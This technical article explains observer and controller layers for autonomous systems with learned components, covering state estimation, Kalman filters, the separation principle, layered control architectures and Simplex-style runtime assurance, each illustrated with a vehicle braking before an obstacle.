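# Observer and controller layers in autonomous systems with learned components

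## What observers, controllers and layers are

Observer and controller layers are parts of a control system that surround a component nobody can fully verify. They estimate what the machine is doing, check what the component proposes and switch to a simpler controller if the proposal fails the check. Engineers build them into cars, aircraft, drones and robots in which a neural network or another trained model handles some of the perception, planning or steering. Engineers use the term "runtime assurance" for limiting an unverified component with checks during operation.

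The terms come from control theory, robotics and software engineering, and two of them each have two meanings. An "observer" may be an algorithm that estimates a quantity or one that outputs a verdict. A "layer" may carry out one stage of a task or act as a supervisor. The example of a vehicle driving along a straight road towards a stationary obstacle illustrates these differences.

### The control loop

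Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Here the plant is the vehicle with its road. Let d be the gap to the obstacle in metres and v the speed in metres per second. The brakes can slow the vehicle by at most 5 m/s², and the motor can speed it up by at most 2 m/s². The gap shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate a, the acceleration that the controller commands:

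d′ = −v, v′ = a, with −5 ≤ a ≤ 2.

The pair (d, v) is the state of the plant. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as a minimal set of variables that, together with the future inputs, determines how the system evolves, regardless of what happened earlier. The gap alone is not enough, because a vehicle 30 metres from the obstacle can easily stop in time at 5 m/s but not at 25 m/s. The choice of state variables also depends on the model's purpose. A model for city driving can leave out the tyres and suspension, which a racing team has to include. The model above accounts for tyre grip only through the constant 5, which is wrong on ice.

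A controller has no direct access to the state, so the state must be inferred from sensor measurements. This is called state estimation. The measurements may be noisy or incomplete (a satellite receiver gives a position but no heading). The controller then computes a command, the actuators turn it into braking or driving force, the plant responds, and the sensors measure the result. Using these new measurements to compute the next command is called feedback, and it lets the system correct for slopes, gusts and errors in the model. In the example, a safety check runs every 0.1 s, in which time a vehicle at 10 m/s travels one metre.

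### Safe, invariant and recoverable

A safe set contains the states that break no safety requirement at this moment. For the vehicle, it is every state with d ≥ 0, if stopping just as it touches the obstacle counts as safe. A collision can already be unavoidable from a state in the safe set. Under full braking, the stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. A vehicle doing 10 m/s at 8 m from the obstacle is in the safe set, but even under full braking it will hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

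An invariant set is a set of states that the plant, under a given controller, never leaves once inside. Suppose the controller brakes fully until the vehicle stands still. The gap d and the stopping distance v²/10 then both shrink at the rate v, so the reserve d − v²/10 stays constant. A vehicle that starts with a reserve of 3 m stops with 3 m to spare. The set of states with d ≥ v²/10 is therefore invariant under full braking, and it lies entirely inside the safe set.

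A fallback controller is a simple, verified controller that takes over when something is wrong. In the example, it applies full braking. Its recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe indefinitely, here d ≥ v²/10. The region depends on the fallback and on the assumptions behind it. If rain halves the available braking to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance from 10 m/s doubles to 20 m, so a gap of 15 m is no longer enough. A fallback that could also steer round the obstacle would have a larger region but would be harder to verify.

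*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to actions. It counts an action as viable if executing it keeps the safety requirement satisfied and the fallback feasible. By that standard, a vehicle may not accelerate past the last point where full braking would still stop it in time, even if the road ahead is still clear.

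### Where learned components sit, and why they resist verification

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training, and it can be almost anywhere in the loop. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical autonomous vehicle with eight vision components in its perception subsystem. Designers can also train the modules that fuse sensor data, plan the trajectory and execute it, or build them conventionally. In the example, one network might estimate d from a camera image, another might choose the speed profile, and a third might output a.

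Within the feedback part of the loop, *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes learning that changes the controller's output or parameters, learning that sets targets for a lower controller, and learning that supplies the predictive model. The position of the learned component affects which errors the rest of the loop can correct. A conventional controller with a learned correction on top keeps its own feedback law, but a wrong predictive model can produce bad plans that accurate tracking cannot fix. At the extreme, some systems map images and instructions directly to actions. Gammelli and colleagues point out that such a system must still see, decide and act, though the boundaries between those functions blur. As a result, the system may hold no explicit value of d for a safety engineer to inspect.

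*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) uses aviation practice to explain why ordinary verification fails on these components. DO-178C, the guidance for civil aircraft software, calls for developers to show that a program implements its requirements and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise, because untested code may contain a function that the requirements don't call for. This assumes that each piece of code exists to meet some requirement, which is not true of a neural network. Its code is a set of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single image exercises most of it. The network's behaviour depends on its trained weights, which no engineer derived from a requirement, so even complete coverage of the code shows almost nothing about that behaviour.

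More testing does not close the gap. The National Academies describe the training data as, in effect, the specification of a learned component, and no one can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has more than 10^24,000 possible values. Developers have to assume that the component behaves smoothly between its training examples. That assumption can fail in ways that do not show up in average accuracy. For example, one classifier told bears from dogs largely by the snow behind the bears. Formal proof offers limited help. Researchers can prove that some networks tolerate small, bounded changes to the pixels, but those methods do not scale to large networks, and nobody knows how to state the property "there is a car in this image" in terms of pixels.

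### Two senses of "observer"

In control theory, an observer, or state observer, is an algorithm that estimates the state from measurements and a model. For the vehicle, it outputs a gap and a speed, such as 42 m and 14.8 m/s. In runtime assurance, the word often means a monitor, an algorithm that outputs a verdict on whether a state, an action or a learned component is acceptable. A checker consists of a monitor and the logic that lets an action through, changes it or replaces it.

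Cofer lists four things a monitor can check: the learned component's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, and the state of the whole system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about such systems, divide monitoring among an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. A monitor that guards against collision needs an estimate of the vehicle's position, but one that compares incoming images with the training data does not.

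Cofer's demonstration with a taxiing aircraft shows this dependence. A network located the centre line in camera images, and the steering followed that line. Three conventional monitors each estimated the aircraft's sideways deviation, one from satellite velocity, one from a hand-written line detector and one from inertial acceleration. A selector picked the estimate with the highest confidence, and another module then issued a "normal", "slow" or "halt" command. The team had trained the network only on morning images, and when they ran it at four in the afternoon, the monitors intervened to prevent a violation. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not how reliably, because Cofer's slides give no failure rates.

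The monitor's verdict depends on the state estimate, so an error in the estimate can make the verdict wrong. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and is 9 m from the obstacle, but the state observer estimates 11 m. The monitor correctly compares 11 m with the stopping distance of 10 m and accepts the state, although the vehicle is too close to stop in time. Wan and colleagues show more generally that if the check itself is deterministic, all the statistical risk of a wrong admission comes from the state estimation. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) likewise acknowledges that even an ideal monitor may misjudge the risk, because it works from observations that do not fully match the system's states.

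Cofer raises a related doubt about whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. In the obstacle example, the rule d ≥ v²/10 is simple, but if d comes from a camera and a neural network, the rule depends on the same kind of component it is meant to check.

### Layers that divide the task

One kind of layering splits a task by time scale. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, describe a common pattern with three layers. A decision layer chooses goals slowly, using complex logic. A trajectory layer turns the goals into a path over time. A feedback layer follows the path using simple calculations, repeated more than 1,000 times a second on many robots. Gammelli and colleagues put decisions on a time scale of seconds to minutes and motion planning on a scale of hundreds of milliseconds to seconds.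 The drone in their example plans trajectories about 10 times a second and corrects its flight about 200 times a second.

The decision layer chooses whether the vehicle stops behind the obstacle or changes lane. The trajectory layer computes a speed profile that brings it to a gentle stop. The feedback layer adjusts brake pressure many times a second to hold that profile on a slope or in a headwind.

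Matni and colleagues derive this division from the single large problem of finding a control policy whose motion fulfils a logically specified task, obeys the plant's dynamics and keeps state and input within their limits. The problem mixes discrete choices with continuous motion and is usually intractable as a whole. Alongside the true state x, they introduce two redundant variables: a discrete plan s, which lists the regions to pass through, and a reference trajectory r. They first require all three to agree, so that the rewritten problem is equivalent to the original. They then drop most of this requirement, which splits the problem into one small problem per layer but allows the true state to differ from the reference by a tracking error, e = x − r. If the feedback layer can bound that error, the trajectory layer can plan inside limits tightened by the same amount. For example, if a vehicle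 may end up half a metre closer to an obstacle than planned, it should plan to stop at least half a metre short of the obstacle.

The paper also gives a condition on how fast neighbouring layers must work. Let h measure the distance from danger. The upper layer commands a velocity under which h shrinks no faster than the rate α, and the lower layer reduces the velocity error to at most M·exp(−λt) times its initial size. The system stays safe if λ exceeds α and h starts at or above K·M·|e₀|/(λ − α), where e₀ is the initial velocity error and K limits how steeply h varies with position. For the vehicle, let h = d, so K = 1, and let the upper layer cap the speed at 0.25·d, or 10 m/s at 40 m, so α = 0.25 per second. The vehicle arrives at 11 m/s, and its feedback layer removes the excess 1 m/s at the rate λ = 1.25 per second with M = 1. The theorem requires a gap of at least 1/(1.25 − 0.25) =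 1 m. The actual gap is 40 m, and the manoeuvre needs at most 4 m/s² of braking. The guarantee would not hold if λ were below 0.25.

An experiment in which ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walked across stepping stones supports placing safety constraints in more than one layer. With the constraint in both the planning and feedback layers, the robot missed no stone in 140 steps, compared with 5 failures with the constraint only in the feedback layer and 6 with it only in the planning layer. These counts are small and come from one robot. The theory is also limited for learned components because its derivation assumes an exact model and a fully known state, and Matni and colleagues leave learning outside its scope. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) takes a step toward including learning by placing a learned planner above a robust feedback controller, which passes guaranteed bounds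 on uncertainty back to the planner.

### Layers that supervise

The other kind of layering lets one component overrule another. In the vehicle, a learned controller proposes an acceleration. The checker uses the current estimate of d and v to compute the state that 0.1 s of that acceleration would produce, and tests whether that state lies in the recoverable region. If it does, the command goes to the actuators; otherwise, the checker commands full braking.

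The two arrangements both appear as stacked boxes on a diagram, but they fail differently. A vehicle that loses its trajectory layer has nothing to follow, while one that loses its checker drives exactly as before until the learned controller proposes something dangerous. Supervision attracts engineers because it provides a division that Wan and colleagues call separation. If the safety argument rests on the checker, developers can retrain or replace the learned component without repeating the argument. This requires, among other things, that the learned component have no route to the actuators that bypasses the checker.

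Many designs contain both. In the five-layer robot architecture of *A Unified Control Framework, Mathematical Model, and Five-layer Closed-loop Case Study* (2026), one layer computes an optimal sequence of commands, and the layer beneath converts the desired command into a safe and feasible one. The lower layer is both a faster stage in the division of labour and a supervisor of the layer above. Matni and colleagues similarly put a safety filter, which changes a proposed command as little as safety allows, inside the layer that generates the reference.

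### Origins

These ideas arose separately. In the 1960s Rodolf Kalman and David Luenberger developed general methods for reconstructing a system's state from measurements, and the Apollo programme divided spaceflight into guidance, navigation and control, with navigation estimating the state. In the 1980s and 1990s roboticists built layered architectures. In Rodney Brooks's, higher behaviours could override lower ones, and later designs separated slow deliberation from fast reaction. The Simplex architecture of the late 1990s, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) credits to Seto and colleagues and to Sha, paired an untrusted controller with a trusted fallback and a rule for switching between them. In the 2000s researchers in Organic Computing, a programme on self-organising technical systems, used the term "observer/controller" for a unit that watches such a system and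 intervenes in it.

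## How a state observer estimates what cannot be measured

The checker in the obstacle example compares the gap d with the stopping distance, so it also needs the speed v. Suppose the vehicle has only one sensor, which measures the gap every 0.1 s. A state observer can estimate the speed from these measurements and a model of how the vehicle moves.

### Predicting and correcting

If the acceleration a stays constant between two measurements, the gap and speed change as follows, where ⁺ marks the value 0.1 s later:

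d⁺ = d − 0.1v − 0.005a, v⁺ = v + 0.1a.

This is a linear model, which has the general form x⁺ = Ax + Bu with measured output y = Cx, where x is the state and u is the command. For the vehicle, A has the rows (1, −0.1) and (0, 1). C is the row (1, 0) because the sensor measures the gap but not the speed.

David Luenberger published the standard observer for linear models in 1964. It keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and updates it at every step:

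x̂⁺ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂).

The terms Ax̂ + Bu predict the next state from the current estimate and the command. The last term corrects the prediction by adding a gain L times the difference between the measured and expected outputs. *Layered Control of Partially Observed Stochastic Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and Pappas, 2026) uses the same structure for nonlinear plants, with the nonlinear model in place of A, B and C.

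Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives

e⁺ = Ax + Bu − Ax̂ − Bu − L(Cx − Cx̂) = (A − LC)e.

The command cancels out, so the error develops the same way whether the vehicle brakes or accelerates. The error shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue of A − LC has an absolute value below 1. Engineers call these eigenvalues the observer's poles, and poles closer to zero make the error shrink faster.

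With L = (1, −2.5), A − LC has rows (0, −0.1) and (2.5, 1). Its characteristic polynomial is λ² − λ + 0.25 = (λ − 0.5)², so both poles lie at 0.5. Suppose the vehicle travels at 12 m/s, and the observer starts with the correct gap but a speed estimate of 10 m/s.

| Time (s) | Gap error (m) | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.15 | 1 |
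| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | −0.0625 | 0.375 |

The first measurement matches the expected gap, so the observer makes no correction. By the second measurement, the vehicle has come 0.2 m closer than predicted, and the observer raises its speed estimate by 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 m/s. After five steps, the speed error is down to 0.375 m/s.

A larger gain would correct the estimate faster. The gain L = (2, −10) puts both poles at zero and removes any initial estimation error in two steps. But a random error of 0.1 m in one measurement then shifts the speed estimate by 1 m/s, compared with 0.25 m/s for the slower observer.

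The command cancels out of the estimation error only if the model is exact. Suppose the checker commands full braking at 5 m/s², but on a wet road the vehicle slows at only 2.5 m/s². The model predicts too much slowing at every step, and the slower observer's error settles at −0.1 m for the gap and 0.875 m/s for the speed. The vehicle is closer and faster than estimated, so both errors make the situation look safer than it is.

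### Observability

No choice of L helps if the measurements carry too little information. A system is observable if its outputs over time, together with the known inputs, determine its initial state uniquely. A linear system with n state variables is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. With a gap sensor, the rows are (1, 0) and (1, −0.1), which have rank 2, so the vehicle is observable. Two gap readings and the known acceleration determine the speed. With only a speedometer, both rows would be (0, 1) and the rank would be 1, so no algorithm could recover the initial gap.

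Engineers can also apply the test to unknown influences on the plant. *Neural Observer with Lyapunov Stability Guarantee for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2022) treats the uncertain part of a model as an additional state for the observer to estimate, an idea from active disturbance rejection control. If engineers add a third state to the vehicle's model for the unexpected change in acceleration, the gap sensor still gives full rank. The observer could then estimate the lost braking on the wet road and remove the lasting speed error, provided the loss changes slowly.

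### The Kalman filter and the innovation test

The Kalman filter has the same structure as the Luenberger observer but derives its gain from noise levels. It assumes that random disturbances act on the plant and random errors on the sensor, both Gaussian, with zero mean and known covariance. Let Σ be the covariance of the estimation error and R that of the measurement noise. Once the filter has settled, its gain is

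L = AΣCᵀ(CΣCᵀ + R)⁻¹,

and Σ solves an equation (the Riccati equation) that balances the uncertainty added by noise against the uncertainty removed by measurement. For a linear system with this kind of noise, no other gain gives a smaller mean squared error.

If a filter estimates only the gap, and its prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the sensor measurement one of 0.4 m, the filter moves its prediction 36% of the way toward the measurement, because 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36. The corrected gap has a standard deviation of 0.24 m, lower than that of either source. The filter would give a noisier sensor less weight.

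The difference between measured and predicted output, y − Cx̂, is the innovation. When the model and noise levels are right, it has zero mean, its covariance is CΣCᵀ + R, and it is uncorrelated with past measurements. Stamouli and colleagues use these three properties in their proofs. They also make the innovation useful for detecting faults. In the example, the innovation should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 m. A gap reading 3 m away from the prediction is six standard deviations out, so something is wrong with the sensor, the model or the previous estimate, though this test can't identify which.

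A lower alarm threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 1.5 m, goes off by chance in about 0.27% of checks, which at ten checks a second is one false alarm every 37 seconds. Averaging over many innovations reduces false alarms and exposes small persistent errors, but detecting a steady offset of 0.1 m at three standard deviations would take about 225 readings, or more than 22 seconds. A vehicle braking from 10 m/s on the wet road stops or hits the obstacle within 4 seconds.

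### The separation principle

A controller designed for the true state has to use the estimate instead. *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (2026) states the separation principle, which says that engineers can design the controller and the observer for a linear system independently if the system is controllable (the inputs can steer it to any state) and observable. The principle follows from the error equation. The command does not affect the estimation error, so the error acts on the controller as a disturbance that fades away. If the controller applies u = −Kx̂, the poles of the complete loop are those of A − BK and those of A − LC.

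*A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) gives the conditions for a stronger version that covers noise: a linear model, Gaussian noise and observations that do not depend on the control. Under these conditions, a Kalman filter combined with the linear-quadratic regulator, the controller that would be optimal if the state were known, is optimal for the whole problem. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes a more general form, in which the estimator passes on the full probability distribution of the state and the controller uses it to choose an action. A checker that compares a single estimated gap with a stopping distance uses much less information than the full distribution contains.

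Separation breaks down when actions change what the sensors can measure. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which one input takes effort but does not move the state, so the usual controller sets it to zero. Because the measurement depends on that input, the controller then never receives any information about the state. A camera that blurs at speed is a milder case, because slowing down early would also improve the estimate.

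For nonlinear systems there is no general separation principle. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, prove one under four conditions:

- With the true state fed to the controller, the plant is contracting, meaning that any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially.
- The controller's output and the plant's response change at a limited rate with their inputs.
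- An observer that receives the exact output reproduces the plant's dynamics exactly.
- The observer is itself contracting.

The plant then converges to its target from any starting point. When such conditions don't hold, the two designs can interfere with each other. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) analyses nonlinear machines with fewer actuators than directions of motion and derives a lasting error. This error depends on the balance between controller and observer, so a better observer alone may not remove it.

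None of these theorems guarantees safety on the way to the target. In the bound that Gokhale and colleagues derive, an initial estimation error adds a term to the plant's deviation that grows at first and fades later. For example, suppose the vehicle is 14.5 m from the obstacle at a true speed of 12 m/s, and the learned controller commands it to hold that speed. The stopping distance is 14.4 m, so a checker with access to the true state would brake immediately and stop the vehicle 0.1 m short of the obstacle. With the observer from the table, whose speed estimate starts at 10 m/s, the checker accepts the command at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 s and brakes only at 0.3 s, when the gap is 10.9 m. The observer converges as the theory predicts, but too late to keep the vehicle from hitting the obstacle at about 5.9 m/s.

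### When a neural network produces the measurement

In many vehicles, a neural network estimates the gap from camera images. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, explain that the usual model of zero-mean noise of fixed size does not fit such a sensor, because the network's error depends on its training data and on the state of the plant. Their model makes part of the error proportional to the measured quantity. If that part has a standard deviation of 10%, a 40 m gap is uncertain by 4 m and a 10 m gap by 1 m. Their filter gives less weight to measurements with a larger expected error, but someone still has to supply the right proportion.

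An error that is not zero on average does more damage than scatter. Suppose the network overestimates every gap by 2 m, perhaps because the obstacle is smaller than the ones in its training images. The measurements then fit a vehicle that is 2 m further back and moving at the same speed. After a brief disturbance, the Luenberger observer settles on that false state, and the innovation returns to zero. Such an offset could be why the checker in the earlier example accepted an estimate of 11 m when the true gap was 9 m. Changing the gain would not help. If the unknown offset is added as a third state, the observability matrix has rank 2 instead of 3, so the offset is unobservable. An offset that grows by 0.5 m every second is worse, since it also makes the vehicle appear 0.5 m/s slower than it is. A second, independent measurement of the gap could expose either error.

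Large sudden errors are easier to find. If the network fails to detect the obstacle and measures the gap to a wall 60 m behind the obstacle, the innovation jumps by 60 m and the test rejects the reading. But if the network keeps returning the longer gap, the observer must either keep rejecting it or accept it. While the observer rejects the readings, it runs on prediction alone, and a remaining speed error of 0.4 m/s adds 0.4 m to the gap error every second.

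Tuning a filter more closely to its training data can make it less robust to changes in sensor noise. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, studied linear filters whose designers estimate the sensor's noise from training data. They defined a filter's sensitivity as the rate at which its mean squared error grows when the noise covariance changes. For linear systems that are stable without control, they proved that the lowest achievable sensitivity rises strictly as the designer demands a smaller error under training conditions. Among the filters that achieve the lowest sensitivity for their error, the Kalman filter has the smallest error and the highest sensitivity. At the other extreme, a filter with zero gain ignores the sensor, so changes in the noise don't affect it, but it is useless for finding an obstacle. In their example,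 which used the driving simulator CARLA, the noise was the error of a camera-based network, and its distribution was different in rain than in clear weather.

Error bounds for learned perception hold only under certain conditions. The bound in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) holds with a stated probability and depends on training examples close to the current observation. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) builds a limited measurement error into the safety condition itself. Such safety margins, formal contracts on a perception system's error, and monitors for unfamiliar inputs are all meant to supply what the separation principle assumes.

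### Observers that are themselves learned

Part of the observer can also be trained. Chen and colleagues keep the known linear model of the plant but replace the gain L with a neural network that turns the output difference y − ŷ into a correction. To show that the estimate converges, they use a Lyapunov function, V = eᵀPe, which is positive whenever the estimation error e is nonzero. If V decreases fast enough along every possible motion, the error shrinks exponentially.

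The difficulty is that the network is nonlinear. The proof gets around this by using only one property of each activation function, the nonlinear step inside an artificial neuron: its graph stays between two straight lines. For example, tanh(s) always lies between 0 and s. This reduces the question to a linear matrix inequality, a type of condition that standard software can check. If the software finds a suitable matrix P, then

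‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖ ≤ M·exp(−κt)·(‖x(0)‖ + ‖x̂(0)‖)

for every pair of initial states, with positive constants M and κ. The guarantee applies to the actual trained weights and does not depend on which states the training data covered. Under some further conditions on the weights, P exists only if the plant is observable, so learning does not make up for a missing sensor.

This theorem assumes a known linear plant and a noise-free output. For the vehicle, it would guarantee that the speed estimate converges when the gap measurement is perfect, but it would guarantee nothing when a network estimates the gap incorrectly. The versions for uncertain nonlinear plants require bounds on the uncertainty and its derivatives.

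Another family, the Kazantzis–Kravaris/Luenberger (KKL) observers, is designed for nonlinear plants. A mapping T converts the plant's state into new coordinates z, which follow stable linear dynamics driven by the measurement. The observer simulates z and converts it back into a state estimate. Since T and its inverse rarely have a formula, researchers train neural networks to approximate both. Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, point out that the estimation error may then no longer converge to zero. They bound the remaining error using the largest mismatch in the learned dynamics, the largest error from converting a state to z and back, and the steepness of the learned inverse. A verification program computed limits on all three over a whole region of states.

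For two simulated oscillators, the certified bounds on the eventual error were 0.181 and 0.112. The second was the Van der Pol oscillator, whose position swings between about −2.1 and 2.1. Adding measurement noise of at most 0.033 raised its bound to 0.685, about a third of that amplitude. The certificate therefore gives a valid but loose bound, and it requires a known limit on the noise.

In a follow-up, *Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees*, Berin-Costain, Liu and Morris (2026) remove the lasting error. Their network has an exact inverse by construction, which the observer uses to calculate and cancel the mismatch in its own dynamics. On the chaotic Lorenz system with noise of up to 0.01, the root-mean-square error was 0.0128, compared with 1.20 for an earlier learned observer. Without noise, the error fell to the limit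 of numerical accuracy. The proof requires that the observer start close enough to the true state and that the dynamics around it be contracting. The team checked these conditions only at sampled points, so violations between them are possible.

Contraction makes estimates from different starting points approach each other, but they may all approach the same wrong value. *Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* (2026) presents an observer that is contracting everywhere and handled noise well in two simulations, but leaves bounds on its approximation error to later work. The certified KKL bounds are also limited for vehicles because they apply only to plants without control inputs. Extending them to controlled plants is still an open problem.

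### Layers with separate estimates

The layered theory of Matni and colleagues assumed that every layer knows the true state. Stamouli and colleagues drop this assumption for two layers. The upper layer controls a simple system, such as a quadcopter, and the lower layer has to make a more complicated one, such as a six-rotor drone carrying a camera, behave in the same way. Each layer has its own sensors and its own Kalman filter. The lower controller also receives the upper layer's command u₁ and estimate x̂₁, which it combines with its own estimate x̂₂:

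u₂ = Ru₁ + Qx̂₁ + K(x̂₂ − Px̂₁).

The matrix P maps the upper system's state into the lower system's coordinates. The first two terms reproduce the upper system's motion, and the third corrects any deviation from it.

The construction requires known linear models, independent Gaussian noise with known covariance, limited upper-layer commands and Kalman filters that have already settled. The lower system must be stabilisable, and matrices P and Q must exist that allow it to reproduce the upper one's dynamics and outputs. A function V then measures how far the two estimates disagree. At each step its expected value shrinks by a factor ρ below 1 and grows by at most a constant α, which gives a limit on the expected distance between the two systems' outputs at any time:

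ε = √(max{V₀, α/(1 − ρ)} + r),

where V₀ is the initial value of V and r the total variance of the measurement noise. Engineers can calculate ε before building anything and redesign the layers if it is too large. In simulation, the bound was 0.21 for a small aircraft with added control surfaces and 0.38 for the six-rotor drone. The average over 200 runs stayed close to the bound in both cases.

A checker can rely on ε only as a bound on the expected distance. If the average distance is at most 0.38, the distance at a given moment could still exceed 3.8 with a probability of up to 10%. An upper layer that plans to stop half a metre short of an obstacle must therefore allow for deviations larger than ε.

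## Checking the learned controller: switching and filtering

A checker can deal with an unsafe command by switching to the fallback controller or by filtering, which changes the command only as much as safety requires. Both methods require a description of the states from which the vehicle can still recover. The calculations below assume that the checker also receives the true gap and speed.

### The Simplex architecture

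Simplex, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), is the standard design for switching. Its original purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and update them during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). It consists of the learned controller, the fallback controller and the decision logic that chooses between them. At every check, the logic accepts the learned controller's command only if it would leave the vehicle in the recoverable region at the next check. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

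The logic has to check where the vehicle will be one period later, because it cannot intervene again until the next check. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the learned controller proposes the maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². In 0.1 s the vehicle would cover 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.2²/10 = 10.40 m to stop. The logic can therefore accept the proposal only if the gap is at least 11.41 m. If it tested only the current state, it would accept the proposal at any gap down to 10 m. From a gap of 10.5 m, the vehicle would then hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s, even with full braking from the next check onwards. Lower accelerations require smaller gaps, so the logic can let the vehicle hold its speed at 10 m/s down to a gap of 11 m.

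Some designers use a simpler rule that lets the learned controller continue unless it would enter an unsafe state within a fixed time. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show with a three-state example why this fails. The learned controller moves the system from the initial state to a second state that breaks no rule, but from there both controllers lead to the unsafe state. A one-step lookahead accepts the first move, and any longer fixed lookahead fails in the same way if the path has enough states. For the vehicle, a 2 s lookahead that assumes constant speed covers 20 m at 10 m/s, which is twice the stopping distance. At 30 m/s it covers 60 m, but the vehicle needs 90 m to stop.

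Later designs keep the three parts but change their roles. Neural Simplex retrains the learned controller during operation, and Perception Simplex applies the Simplex design to obstacle detection. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime layer for machines that use large language and vision models. In their research agenda, these models help with perception and planning but do not control the machine directly.

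### Computing the recoverable region

For the vehicle, the formula d ≥ v²/10 gives the recoverable region. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers compute a region that may leave out some recoverable states but contains no unrecoverable ones.

One method uses a Lyapunov function V, which decreases along every motion under the fallback controller. A motion that starts in the set V ≤ c therefore never leaves it, so the set is invariant. If V is quadratic, the set is an ellipsoid, or an ellipse when there are two state variables. Engineers choose c so that this set fits inside the safe set.

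Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a small example, which can be read in metres and seconds. A machine has to stay within 1 m of a target point and move at no more than 1 m/s. Let x₁ be its distance from the target, x₂ its velocity and −x₁ − x₂ the acceleration that the fallback commands. The function

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

then changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest on the target. The ellipse V ≤ 1 extends to 0.92 m and 0.96 m/s, so it lies within both limits. It covers about 69% of the permitted combinations of position and velocity. Some of the others may also be recoverable, but the ellipse gives no information about them.

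For linear plants with linear limits, solving a linear matrix inequality gives both the fallback controller and the decision logic. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that no comparable direct method exists for nonlinear plants. Researchers can also train a neural network to estimate the region, but then someone has to certify that network, as Nesti and colleagues note.

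Another method, reachability analysis, computes which states the plant can reach. Before operation, engineers can work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the fallback would end up in one of them. The remaining states form the recoverable region. Alternatively, the checker can work forwards during operation, simulating the fallback from the predicted next state and testing whether the path stays safe until it reaches a small set that engineers already know to be invariant. For the vehicle, that set contains the states in which it is stationary short of the obstacle. From 10.2 m/s, the fallback needs 2.04 s to stop, so the checker simulates 21 periods. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its small set may be a circle that it can fly indefinitely.

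Hobbs and colleagues call a region defined in advance "explicit" and one defined by such simulations "implicit". An implicit region is easier to adapt when conditions change, because engineers only have to update the simulation. But the simulation's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. The two kinds of region can also be combined. In the ellipse example, the checker could accept a state outside the ellipse if the simulated fallback brings the machine into it without breaking a limit on the way.

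If the model is uncertain, the checker has to follow every path the plant might take. Suppose engineers can guarantee only that full braking slows the vehicle at 4 to 5 m/s². In the worst case, the stopping distance from 10.2 m/s is 13.0 m, so the checker has to reject full acceleration below a gap of about 14 m instead of 11.41 m. For complicated plants, following all these paths may take more memory and computing time than the machine has. Nesti and colleagues therefore describe a simpler safety envelope, which limits speed and distance from obstacles without a complete model of what could go wrong. They used a Lyapunov region for a pendulum and an envelope for a rover.

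### The containment argument

The decision logic and the recoverable region support the containment argument, which is that a checked system stays safe whatever its learned component does. The argument uses induction over check periods, with the claim that the vehicle is in the recoverable region at every check.

The vehicle must already be in the region at the first check. Suppose it is in the region at some check. If the logic accepts the proposal, the vehicle will be in the region at the next check, because that is the condition the logic tests. If the logic rejects the proposal, the fallback takes over, and the vehicle stays in the region because the region is invariant under the fallback. By induction, the vehicle is in the region at every check.

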